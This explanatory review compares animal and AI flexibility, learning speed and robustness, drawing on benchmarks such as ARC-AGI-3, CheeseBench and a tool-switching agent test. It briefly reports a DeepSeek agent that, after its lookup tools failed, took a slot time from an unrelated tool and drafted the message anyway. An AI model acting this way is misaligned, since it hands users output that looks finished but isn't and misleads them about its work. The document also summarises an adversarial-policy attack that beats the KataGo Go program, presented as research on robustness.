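Older language models earned more when asked to predict the employer's move before choosing their own. At least some of the improvement probably came from the models becoming harder to predict, rather than from reading their opponent. Gemini 2.0 Flash earned more with this instruction even though its predictions were worse than chance, and DeepSeek earned more although its predictions were no better than chance. Without the instruction, DeepSeek had shirked on nearly every round, which made it easy to predict.

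The second game was rock-paper-scissors against three programs, each reasoning at a different level of sophistication. For the language models, the researchers called the moves J, Q and Z, because the usual names are known to bias the models' choices. GPT-5 did better than people against all three programs, by the widest margin against the most sophisticated one. People adapted well to the simplest program but not to the most sophisticated. GPT-5's success without the usual names suggests that it was not relying on familiar phrases about the game.

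People and GPT-5 played under different conditions, though. People had three seconds for each choice and faced the three programs one after another, so they had to notice when their opponent's strategy changed. Each run of GPT-5 faced only one program, so GPT-5 never had to give up a strategy that had worked against a previous opponent. The researchers later combined runs to make artificial participants that appeared to have played all three programs.

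## Learning unfamiliar tasks and changing course

Flexibility means working out a goal that nobody has stated and revising a method that has stopped working. A fox needs both abilities, because it has to discover where the food is when it moves into a new territory, and the gap under a fence that it used last week may be blocked tonight. Laboratory animals have to work out the goal in almost every experiment, because the experimenter can't explain the task to them. Researchers usually explain the task to language models, so they have to withhold the explanation to test this ability.

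### Reversals and shifts in rats

In a reversal-learning experiment, an animal learns that one of two options brings food, and the experimenter then moves the food to the other option without any signal. A rat might learn to turn left in a T-shaped maze and then find food only on the right. Once it has adjusted, the experimenter can swap the sides again. In 1954 Dufort, Guttman and Kimble reported that rats improved over a series of such reversals until they changed sides after a single unrewarded turn.

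The improvement across reversals is more informative than performance on any one of them. A learner that only raises and lowers stored values has to unlearn the previously rewarded side every time, so it should make about as many errors on the tenth reversal as on the first. The rats had learned something about the reversals themselves, such as to repeat a choice that was rewarded and change one that wasn't. But they could have learned this by association too, if the result of one choice became a cue for the next.

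Set-shifting means dropping a rule that has worked and adopting another when the hidden rule changes. The standard test for people is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. A person sorts cards by colour, shape or number, hears only whether each choice was right, and has to notice when the tester changes the rule without saying so. If the person keeps sorting by the old rule, psychologists call this a perseverative error.

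In 2000 Birrell and Brown published a version for rats, which dug for food in bowls that differed in smell and in the material that filled them. Once the rats had learned to find the food by smell, for example, the experimenter brought in new smells and materials, and either kept smell as the clue or made the material the clue. The bowls were unfamiliar in both cases, so a rat that had learned only about particular bowls should have found both equally hard. The rats needed more trials when the kind of clue changed, apparently because they had come to expect that smell would matter. Damage to the medial frontal cortex made this shift harder but did not affect reversals, so an animal can be good at one kind of flexibility and bad at another.

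### The digger wasp

The best-known example of an inflexible animal is the digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. The female paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance. She goes in alone, apparently to inspect the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a short distance while she is below, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who described this in 1879, moved one wasp's cricket about forty times, and she repeated the routine every time. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter later made the wasp a standard example of behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical.

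In *The Sphex Story* (2013), the philosopher Fred Keijzer traced the anecdote through its sources and found that endless repetition was not the normal result. Fabre had also tested another group of wasps, which took the cricket straight inside after two or three interruptions. Later experimenters got mixed results too. People who retold the story mostly left these findings out.

Even the wasp that repeated her routine forty times in Fabre's test is hard to interpret. A paralysed cricket does not move by itself, so its absence could mean an intruder is near the burrow, and another inspection might be worthwhile. Repeating the routine also took little except time. Fabre's test had no clear point at which a sensible wasp should have changed her method, whereas in a reversal experiment the old choice stops bringing food and the other choice starts to. To call an animal or a machine inflexible,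 a researcher needs to show that it had evidence that its method was failing and that a better one was available.

### Tools that stop working without notice

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) applies the idea behind the card-sorting test to language-model agents. In the main experiment, the agent is an office assistant. On each turn, a simulated user asks for a meeting, and the agent has to find a free slot, check details such as the participants' preferences, and draft a message. The agent can look up slots with three groups of tools, A, B and C, which do the same job under different names. Only one group works at a time, and calls to the others fail without explanation. Group A works for the first 15 turns, then group B replaces it without announcement.

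After turn 40, Ye copied the session and continued it in three ways. Group A worked again in one copy, and group C worked for the first time in another. In the third, group B kept working as a control, so nothing an agent did there could be a reaction to a new change. The two copies with a change were split again in the same way after turn 65, and every run ended by turn 90.

The main measure starts with *s*, the share of slot-lookup calls that went to the working group in the stretch after a change. Ye multiplies these shares:

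Φ = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_K

An agent that calls only working tools scores 1. An agent that calls one working tool and one failing tool on every turn has a share of 0.5 in each stretch, so it scores 0.25 after two stretches and 0.125 after three, even though it finds a slot every time. An agent that never finds the working group in one stretch scores 0, however well it does in the others.

The first two columns of figures below come from the turns after C first replaced B. The last two give the average Φ across all the different endings.

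| Model | Requests completed | Turns with no call to C | Φ with the usual instructions | Φ when told to switch after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 13% | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 66% | 34% | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 60% | 39% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 39% | 57% | 0.25 | 0.32 |

DeepSeek tended to pick one group early and stay with it. In one run it chose A at the start and kept calling it through both changes. When the lookups failed, it noted "All failed", took a time from a tool meant for comparing time zones, and drafted the message anyway. It did much the same for all 25 turns after C became the working group. This resembles the wasp in the popular story, though the agent had much better evidence that its method was failing, and the alternatives were on its list of tools. But the failures never forced it to stop, because it could still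 produce a plausible draft.

Failing to call the working group is a perseverative error only if the agent had already adopted the old one. Ye therefore counted the runs in which each model made at least 80% of its calls to B just before B stopped working. There were 12 such runs out of 16 for DeepSeek and 10 for Gemini. When the models missed C in those runs, they almost always called B instead, as people do when they keep sorting cards by the old rule. MiMo had settled on B in only two runs, so most of its errors seem to come from never finding a stable rule.

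GPT-5.5, by contrast, usually called the working group but kept calling others, which gave it one of the lowest values of Φ and the highest rate of completed requests. Claude Opus 4.8, which Ye tested in only six runs, did the same when C was new, completing 99% of requests. But when A came back into service, Claude made 97% of its calls to A.

Calling several tools may be sensible hedging. A tool that has failed once without notice may fail again, and an agent that also calls a second tool will still get an answer. Engineers build spare components into computer systems for the same reason. The extra calls take time and may exceed a service's limits, so whether they are worthwhile depends on how much a missed answer would matter. A lower Φ therefore does not always mean worse behaviour.

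Hedging is less useful in Ye's test than in many real situations, because the agent learns of each failure immediately and can try another tool on the same turn. Φ also ignores the order of the calls. An agent that hedges by calling C first and then checking A could therefore have the same Φ as one that has hardly changed its method and still tries A and B unsuccessfully on every turn before calling C. A version that allowed only one lookup per turn would be closer to the rat experiments, since a rat has to choose one bowl.

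Ye also tested the agents after telling them to reuse whatever had just succeeded, switch groups as soon as it failed, and avoid mixing groups (last column of the table). GPT-5.5's average rose from 0.14 to 0.86. Since it was already completing most requests, much of this rise probably came from dropping the extra calls. The instructions also state the strategy that the rats had to discover over many reversals. GPT-5.5 could clearly change course when told how, but that is a lesser ability than doing so unprompted. MiMo and Gemini hardly improved even with the instructions, which is stronger evidence of rigidity than their scores without them.

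In a small follow-up, a clearer warning did not help as much as these instructions. When a tool failed, the message said it was temporarily unavailable. GPT-5.5's Φ on the path from A to B to C and back to A was 0.05, compared with 0.06 before, and DeepSeek's results also barely changed. Only five GPT-5.5 runs and four DeepSeek runs had the clearer message, so the follow-up could have missed a modest benefit.

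### Nine rodent experiments as text

*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) tests whether models can find the goal for themselves, whereas Ye's agents knew what the user wanted. It adapts nine classic experiments on rats and mice, turning each into a small grid of text characters. The agent can move forward, turn left, turn right or stay where it is, and it receives rewards and penalties as numbers. It can also write itself notes of up to 500 characters. The instructions are the same for all nine tasks and tell the agent to collect as much reward as possible, but not how. They also give general advice that rats don't receive, such as repeating actions that bring a reward and changing those that bring a penalty.

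In the Morris water maze, a rodent swims around a pool until it finds a platform hidden just below the surface. It later finds the platform faster by using landmarks. In the radial arm maze, four of eight arms contain food, and the animal should avoid arms it has already emptied. In the shuttle box, a signal warns of a coming shock, which the animal can avoid by crossing to the other side in time.

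| Agent | Average success |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 82.2% |
| Rats and mice (approximate reference) | 78.9% |
| Best open-weight model (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 68.0% |
| Random agent | 38.0% |
| Simple reinforcement-learning agent | 31.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also scored above the rodent reference. The largest improvement over the open-weight models was in the radial arm maze, where the best open-weight model succeeded on 10% of trials, Opus 4.6 on 90% and Opus 4.7 on all of them. This is good evidence that the newer models can keep track of where they have been within a trial.

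The comparison with rodents is much weaker. Bugaud did not test any animals, but used learning curves from published experiments to estimate how often a trained animal would have met a pass-or-fail criterion. Those experiments measured different things, such as the length of a swim or the number of wrong holes a mouse visited. The reference values also describe animals after several sessions of training, while the models started without any. For the shuttle box, the reference of 70% comes from rats that had exercised on a treadmill. Rats that had not exercised reached about 53%.

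Each model also played every task under three displays: a map from above, a close-up centred on the agent and a rough three-dimensional view. Its score for a task is the best of the three results, which raises scores by chance alone. If an agent's true success rate were 50% under every display, and it had ten trials with each, its best result would average about 63%. Bugaud reports that using only the map lowers scores by about 5 to 15 points, which could put Opus 4.7 either above or below the rodent reference.

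The frontier models (the most capable proprietary ones) mostly had only ten trials per task and display, so the gap between Opus 4.7 and the rodent reference amounts to about seven successes in 90 trials. Bugaud also ran each combination of model and task only once.

The water maze has a more basic fault, which is that the supposedly hidden platform appears as a symbol in the text. A simple program that looked for goal symbols and took the shortest path found it every time. A model may also read the platform's position from the display, so success does not show that it learned the place from landmarks. The star maze also replaces a hidden goal with a visible marker. In both tasks, a model must still work out that the symbol is worth reaching, but this is a different ability from spatial memory.

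Avoidance learning is the exception to the frontier models' success. Most succeeded on only 10% to 40% of trials in the shuttle box, and the best, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 60%. One open-weight model reached 95%, and the simple reinforcement-learning agent, which failed every spatial maze, reached 100%. The task is evidently easy for a program that just links the signal with crossing. Bugaud suggests the frontier models act more cautiously while the rewards are still unclear, and so learn too slowly for 50-step trials.

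That explanation is untested, and the frontier models may instead have had too few trials to learn the task. The standard shuttle-box protocol has 40 trials, many more than these models had. If the task takes several trials to learn, early failures would make up a larger share of their results. Four successes in ten are also compatible with a true success rate from about 17% to 69%. But several models had the same difficulty, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. Running the frontier models for 40 trials and plotting their success over time would show whether they learn slowly or not at all.

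### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a harder test of whether a system can work out an unstated goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions on reasoning in AI, launched it in March 2026 and describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It has 135 small video games, 25 of them public. On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press one of up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the player controls or how to win. The first level of each game is easy and introduces the basic idea, and later levels require the player to combine what it has learned.

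The games' designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". Players should need only basic knowledge of objects, space, simple physics and agents that pursue goals. The games also advance only when the player acts, so reaction speed does not matter.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them completed every level. The foundation reports on this basis that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person may not be able to solve them all.

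Scores depend on how many actions a player uses as well as on how far it gets. Let *h* be roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed a level, and *a* the number the AI system used. Its score for that level is:

S = (h / a)²

A system that uses twice as many actions as the human baseline on a level scores 25%, and one that uses ten times as many scores 1%. A cap limits the bonus for using fewer actions than the baseline. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score. The score for the whole game is an average of the level scores, weighted by level number because early levels are easier and luck can play a part in them.

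Suppose a system completes three levels of a five-level game. It matches people on the first but needs twice as many actions on the second and third. The weights of all five levels add up to 15, so its score is:

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 15%

If it had matched people on all three levels, it would have scored 6/15, or 40%. The score therefore reflects two parts of flexibility, which are whether a system works out the goal and how long it takes to do so.

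The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the 55 games the foundation uses to test commercial models. A model that completed only the first level of every five-level game, but did so as efficiently as people, would have scored about 6.7%, so the models were failing almost from the start.

The reason for these results was less clear. Researchers at Duke University built a harness that let a model run code to retrieve and transform information from its earlier turns. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without the harness and 97.1% with it, but on another game it scored 0.0% with or without it. *ARC-AGI-3* presents this as clear evidence that models can perceive the grids well enough. But code that searches and transforms grids could make up for poor perception as well as poor memory, so the result does not distinguish between them. *Transforming Integer Grids to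 Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues the opposite, that perception rather than planning determines performance.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when the software kept the model's earlier reasoning and compressed long histories. With these two settings, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness.

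### GPT-6 Astra and its two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports results from two harnesses on the same 55 games. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations. The rows show how much reasoning the testers requested.

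| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning made little difference, and even the lowest score was far above the best one in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the Standard harness. The fair comparison uses Astra's Standard harness score of 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement in a short time.

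The Standard harness is better for comparing models, but the Provider Adapter seems fairer for judging what Astra can learn. It lets the model keep its train of thought between moves, as an animal does, without giving it any information about the games. Removing that handicap is like training crows to follow human hands before testing them. Astra's higher score with the adapter shows that much of its failure in the Standard harness came from limits on what it could carry forward.

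With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected that systems able to solve the games would still need much more exploration than people, but acknowledges that this was wrong for the leading models. The comparison favours a system that thinks at length before it moves. People were paid for completing games, so they had little reason to avoid an extra key press that might teach them something. Still, Astra used too few actions to have won by trying moves at random until something worked.

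Astra's notes also give some evidence of how it played. It recorded the positions of objects, what each control did and the moves it planned, in a compact notation of its own. In a separate test, Astra could also write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a pathfinding program, then added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened, revising its model of the game in response to evidence. The people ARC Prize tested had no such tools, so the result applies to Astra together with its programs.

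Prior training on similar games is harder to rule out. The foundation keeps the test games private and tries to make them unlike the public ones. But *ARC-AGI-3* explains how a company could train a model on huge numbers of generated puzzles that resemble a benchmark, and says the foundation believes this happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier ARC tests. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour for each number in a puzzle although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI trained Astra on similar games. If it did, Astra would still have had to work out each new game, but it would have been more familiar with this kind of task than the people were.

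The ARC Prize competition uses another 55 private games, and its entrants do prepare specifically for them. A team from Tufa Labs won a trial competition in 2025, which had only three hidden games, with a score of 12.58%. Its small network learned which actions would change the picture and then explored those. In the 2026 competition, programs had to run offline on a single graphics processor within nine hours. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Tufa Labs won again, with 72.56%. High scores on these games therefore no longer require a very large model, at least when people design a system for them. Faisal also reports that a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a provider adapter.

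ARC Prize does not claim that Astra's result shows human-level general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals. Later levels may add new mechanics, but a player that has worked out a rule can rely on it. Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore strong evidence that a current model can find an unstated goal in a small artificial world. It is much weaker evidence that the model would notice if a rule it had relied on stopped applying.

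### Noticing that the rules have changed

AutumnBench, which Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, tests how well agents learn unfamiliar environments. It has 43 small grid worlds, some like video games and others like natural processes such as plants growing. An agent first explores a world with no goal or reward, and can reset it any number of times. It then faces three kinds of task in a modified version of that world: filling in a hidden part of a scene, planning how to reach a given state, and detecting when the rules change. Because the agent explores without knowing what it will need the knowledge for, it has to learn how the world works rather than just which actions earn points.

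The team compared 517 people with Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to PPC Land, people scored 0.935 out of 1 overall and the models did substantially worse. Detecting changes was especially hard for the models, and Claude scored above zero in only three of the 43 worlds. The human score is higher than an average would be, because the researchers used the 80th percentile of 20 people's scores for each problem. They did this to represent an attentive person, since online participants often don't pay attention. This choice may exaggerate the gap, but it can't explain why Claude scored zero in the other 40 worlds.

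People may have succeeded partly because of how they explored. They used about one action in eight to reset the world, which let them try different actions from the same starting point. They did nothing about as often, which let them see what changed without their input. Clicks and movements made up 98.6% of Claude's actions. A player who never waits will find it hard to tell whether an object moved because of a key press or would have moved anyway.

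When the models had to fill in a hidden part of a scene, they also often kept applying a rule they had learned in the exploration phase, even though new observations contradicted it. More computing power helped in only 25 of the 43 worlds. These results fit Ye's finding that some agents kept using tools that had stopped working, but in AutumnBench the evidence against the old rule was in the scene rather than in an explicit failure message.

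All three models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of what a system such as GPT-6 Astra can do. The models received each scene as an array of colour names, while people saw pictures, so some of the models' errors may have come from misreading the grid. Most of AutumnBench is public, but Warrier and colleagues have kept some of the problems private to prevent leaks. If a model does well on ARC-AGI-3, giving it the private change-detection tasks would show whether it can also tell when a rule it has learned no longer holds.

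## Speed and robustness

ARC-AGI-3 and most of the other tests described so far do not proceed until the player acts. A system could pass them and still be far too slow to hunt, because a vole that has heard a fox will not wait for the fox to move. It also matters how much experience a system needs to learn a task and how far its performance falls when conditions change. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on the others. A racing drone can fly a course faster than champion pilots, but it needs millions of practice attempts and may crash in unfamiliar lighting.

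### How far prey moves during a model call

Animals have delays too. A fox-sized mammal takes tens of milliseconds to make its fastest reflex corrections, such as adjusting a leg after a stumble, and longer to choose what to do. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* gives a delay of roughly 230 milliseconds for elite table-tennis players, compared with 20.2 milliseconds for the company's table-tennis robot, Ace. Without a figure for a hunting fox, this section uses the human one.

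Language models are much slower. *AutoPILOT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured a median of 6.1 seconds per call for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which was playing games from screenshots at low reasoning effort. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured about 19 seconds for the same model at medium effort, and 0.52 seconds for Jev, a "decision model" that scores a list of permitted choices instead of writing text.

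Suppose a rabbit runs at 10 metres per second and a vole at 1 metre per second. Multiplying speed by delay gives the distance each covers before the hunter can respond to what it saw:

| Hunter's delay | Rabbit moves | Vole moves |
|---|---|---|
| Ace, 0.02 s | 0.2 m | 0.02 m |
| Elite table-tennis player, 0.23 s | 2.3 m | 0.23 m |
| Jev, 0.52 s | 5.2 m | 0.52 m |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low effort, 6.1 s | 61 m | 6.1 m |
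| GPT-6.1 Sol, medium effort, 19 s | 190 m | 19 m |

A hunter can partly make up for a delay by aiming ahead. If the rabbit ran in a straight line at a constant speed, a model could fully make up for the delay by aiming 61 metres in front of it. But a rabbit can turn several times in six seconds, and the model can't respond to those turns until its next call. In a 30-second chase it would complete only four calls.

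Some of an agent's delay comes from waiting in a queue or sending data over a network rather than from thinking. *OmniGameArena* (2026) describes a test that pauses a game during each call to a model, then moves the game forward by the time the model took. The researchers left out models whose timings included these delays. That is sensible for comparing models, but in a real chase the delays would still let prey escape from an agent that depends on a distant computer.

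### The same game, live and paused

Researchers can measure how much of a model's failure comes from slowness by testing it on games that run live and on games that pause while it thinks. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) did this with popular games from the 1990s. The best models completed 0.48% of ten live games and 1.6% of a smaller, partly different set of games that paused. Slowness was a handicap, but those models could hardly play even with unlimited time to think.

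The results for newer models are very different. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything-RT*, built 100 small games in which the scene keeps changing between the player's observation and its action. In one, the player enters a code by clicking the keys of a rotating keyboard. GPT-6 Astra played all 100 at several speeds, with its reasoning effort set very high:

| Speed of the game | Games solved |
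|---|---|
| Normal | 9% |
| One quarter | 17% |
| One sixteenth | 48% |
| One sixty-fourth | 57% |
| Paused during each call | 75% |

The live and paused games differed only in the time available, so most of Astra's failures at normal speed came from being slow. Increasing its reasoning effort from low raised the share of games it solved from 58% to 75% when they paused, but only from 8% to 9% when they were live.

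One of the researchers played 20 of the games without having seen them before and solved nine. That score is compatible with a true success rate of about 23% to 68%, and even the bottom of that range is well above Astra's 9%. However, someone who studies such games may be better at them than most people.

*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with 27 people on 20 games and 30 web tasks, such as winning a live auction. Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of the tasks with the clock paused and 14% with the clock running. In the games, people succeeded 72% of the time and the best agent 31.7%. People acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the agents took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds. But the agents received only one image per second, whereas people could watch continuously, so the agents may also have missed things that people saw.

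On the web tasks, the best agent succeeded 52.2% of the time and people 7.3%. Tang and colleagues suggest that people needed more time to understand unfamiliar rules. People can therefore be slower than agents when a task involves a lot of reading.

Faster servers would solve only part of the problem. In another version, Tang and colleagues ignored the real delay and moved the clock forward one second for every 64 tokens a model generated. Claude's success rate rose from 14% to 30%, still far below its 70% with the clock paused, because it generated more text than the tasks left time for.

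A quick response is not enough either. Pan and colleagues tested models on text versions of games such as Snake and Tetris and scored their progress from 0 to 100. GPT-6.1 Sol did better than Jev in five of the six types of game when the games paused, but in live play it averaged 1.51 and Jev averaged 13.51. The highest live average of any model was 16.62, and several models that answered in under half a second averaged less than 5. *GameWorld* (2026) reports a similar result for a small, fast model and a larger, slower one, and both rarely succeeded in live games.

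### Preparing a fast response in advance

A slow model can still be useful in a live game if it thinks beforehand. In Pan and colleagues' method, GPT-6.1 Sol studied Jev's failures between games, tried other moves in paused copies of the games and wrote instructions for Jev. After two rounds, Jev's average score on new tasks rose from 13.51 to 24.19.

Zhao and colleagues let a model write its own controller during the game. The controller is a short program that reads the screen and presses keys, and each step takes about 0.4 seconds. For example, it might locate a spaceship and nearby bullets by their colours and steer the ship away. The model takes over again when the program finishes or signals for help, or when most of the screen changes. On 120 browser games played live, GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 68.6% of attempts with this harness, which also let it send sequences of key presses. It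 succeeded in 38.3% with a harness that allowed only one action per call. In games where doing nothing risked losing, the success rates were 62.5% and 16.7%, respectively.

Speed does not explain the whole improvement. With the games paused, the new harness still led 73.1% to 56.1%, because each attempt allowed only 100 calls and the new harness could carry out a whole plan in one call.

The controller works somewhat like a habit. The model writes this program to achieve a goal, but the program then responds to patterns on the screen. If shooting enemies stopped earning points, a program that did not check the score would keep shooting until the model next checked the game. Using such a program is a reasonable way to act quickly if the model detects in time that it no longer suits the situation.

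The success rates also depend heavily on restarts, which let the model revise its program after a loss and try again. Without restarts, the new harness won only 11.7% of the games in which inaction was dangerous, compared with 8.3% for the older one. A fox can do some of this learning from failure, since it can try another vole after missing one, but a vole has few chances to learn from failed escapes.

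Aggarwal and Welleck found that writing code helped Astra too, raising its live score from 9% to 31%. In the keyboard game, its program found the moving keys by matching images and clicked them within 200 milliseconds. Its live score was still well below the 75% it achieved when the games paused. Such programs are also hard to write when code cannot reliably pick out the important part of a scene.

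### Racing drones and table-tennis robots

Some machines already react faster than any animal needs to for the same task. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich reported that their drone Swift won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots. Popular Science's *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* notes that those races took place in a controlled laboratory setting. In such a setting, external measurements of a drone's true position can help engineers tune it. *On Your Own* (2025) describes a later drone that beat professional pilots in an arena with equipment for these measurements, but was only competitive with a champion in an arena without it.

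MonoRace, a drone built at Delft University of Technology, won a competition against human pilots in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, using one camera and a small onboard computer. According to Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*, it sent 500 commands a second to its motors and flew two laps through 11 gates in 16.56 seconds, faster than three former world champions. But it came third in a race against three other autonomous drones, and *MonoRace* (2026) attributes this result to the drone being unable to avoid collisions.

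A human pilot won the next contest, in January 2026. ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), a press release from the organisers, says that the world champion MinChan Kim narrowly beat a drone built by TII Racing in a best-of-nine final. Khaleej Times' Arabic report says that the final was tied at four races each before the drone hit a gate in the deciding race and could not recover. A researcher from the drone's team told the newspaper that Kim could recover after a crash but the drone could not. She added that unfamiliar lighting could affect its camera and that turbulence from a nearby drone could make it lose control. In a four-drone race earlier that day, two drones hit gates almost immediately and a third spun off course.

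Table tennis leaves even less time, since the ball often travels between shots in under a quarter of a second, according to *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (Mukai, Adodin and colleagues, 2026). Sony's robot Ace has eight joints and a controller trained by reinforcement learning. In April 2025 it won three of five matches against elite players and lost both matches against professionals, according to Onmanorama's *Robot ‘Ace’ outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026). In spring 2026 it beat eight of nine professionals.

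Ace played under official rules with a few changes for safety, such as barring players from the robot's side of the court. It relies on nine synchronised cameras. Humanoid robots can play at a lower level, and *HITTER* (2025) describes one that sustained rallies of up to 106 shots with people. A fox hunts with its own eyes and ears, but the humanoid players at a robot competition in Beijing in August 2026 had no cameras of their own and depended on ten mounted around the table, as Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026) explains.

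These machines can react quickly enough to beat skilled people at a physical task because engineers built each one for a single task. Language models can attempt many tasks but are slower, and writing their own controllers has so far only partly fixed this.

### How much experience learning takes

The ravens that saved stones for later needed only five training trials to learn what a stone was for. In 2021 Matthew Rosenberg and colleagues reported that mice in a large branching maze learned the way to a water spout after about ten rewards. They estimated that this was about a thousand times faster than mice learn the usual laboratory task of choosing between two options. The number of trials an animal needs therefore depends on the task as well as the animal, and an animal can look far quicker on a task that fits the way it normally lives.

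Reinforcement-learning agents usually need much more experience than animals. The two best agents in the Animal-AI competition trained for 20 million and 70 million steps, and MonoRace's training took "millions of tries" in simulation, according to one of its designers quoted in Live Science. A step is a single movement, much smaller than a trial. If an attempt lasts 500 steps, 20 million steps make 40,000 attempts, 8,000 times as many as the ravens had. Rosenberg's mice made about 2,000 decisions an hour in the maze. At that rate, a mouse would need more than a year without rest to make 20 million.

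These comparisons exaggerate the difference, because the agents were learning more than the ravens. An agent starts training unable to steer or recognize a wall, and the competition agents had to prepare for hundreds of different tasks. The ravens could already see, walk and pick things up.

Newer methods also learn from less experience. In 2015 DeepMind reported that a program had learned to play Atari games from about 38 days of play on each. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero outscored human testers on about half of a set of 26 Atari games after only two hours of play on each. It learned a world model and used it to plan its moves.

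One objection to all such comparisons is that an animal has already had a lot of training before it is born. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency* says that a mouse raiding a pantry acts more autonomously than the most sophisticated robots, and attributes animals' skill to hundreds of millions of years of evolution. If evolution counts as training, we should compare the trials an animal needs in its lifetime with the experience a trained model needs to learn something new. On that basis, current models can do very well. In ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra solved most levels in fewer actions than people did, at least in the more generous harness.

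But evolution differs from training in what it can pass on. A fox that learns where voles hide does not pass the lesson on in its genes, and natural selection acts only on how many offspring it leaves. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador pointed out in 2019 that a genome is far too small to specify every connection in a large brain, so it must contain general rules for wiring one. Training a language model, by contrast, adjusts the connections that the model will later use, and can store particular facts and solutions in them. Evolution may have given ravens good eyesight, an interest in objects and an ability to learn quickly, but it can't have given them knowledge of bottle caps or of people who trade food for them.

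The objection therefore rules out comparing a raven's five trials with an agent's 20 million steps as if both had started from nothing. But there seems to be no good way to work out how many training steps the raven's evolution should count as.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

A system can be fast and well trained and still fail when an opponent does something unusual. KataGo is a Go program that plays much better than any person. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The attacker was not good at Go in general, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

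In Go, players capture stones by surrounding them. The attacker's most successful method is to let KataGo surround a small group of stones with a large ring, then surround the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Human experts have learned to use the method without a computer's help and can beat KataGo consistently.

This is cunning in the sense used here, because the attacker wins by exploiting how KataGo will respond. During training, it used KataGo's own network to predict the replies to its moves. Animals have no copy of an opponent's brain to consult, and few can practise against an opponent that never learns from its defeats. Babblers soon stop reacting to a drongo's false alarm when they hear the same one repeatedly, whereas KataGo kept making the same mistake across games.

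Wang and colleagues found that the weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained against the attack. In 2024 Tom Tseng and others from the same group tested three defences: training on positions constructed by hand, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different kind of neural network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. Most of the reliable new attacks were again variations on the ring.

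The attackers had enormous amounts of practice, so their win rates measure KataGo's worst-case performance. In ordinary games the weakness rarely matters. But three defences failed, which suggests that KataGo never learned a general rule about which stones are safe, even though it could beat every professional.

### Moved cameras and moved objects

Robots can fail even without an opponent. In LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, a robot arm handles household objects. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) repeats these tasks after changing one aspect of the situation. The table shows success rates for OpenVLA and its improved version, OpenVLA-OFT, which are robot controllers built from models trained on images and text. On the unchanged tasks, OpenVLA succeeded about 76% of the time and OpenVLA-OFT about 97%. The last column comes from *ΔWAM* (2026), which describes a newer controller that also learns to predict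 what will happen.

| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | ΔWAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 0.8% | 56.4% | 60.9% |
| Robot's starting position | 3.5% | 31.9% | 96.2% |
| Wording of the instruction | 23.0% | 79.5% | 91.2% |
| Lighting | 8.1% | 88.7% | 86.8% |
| Background | 34.8% | 93.3% | 94.1% |
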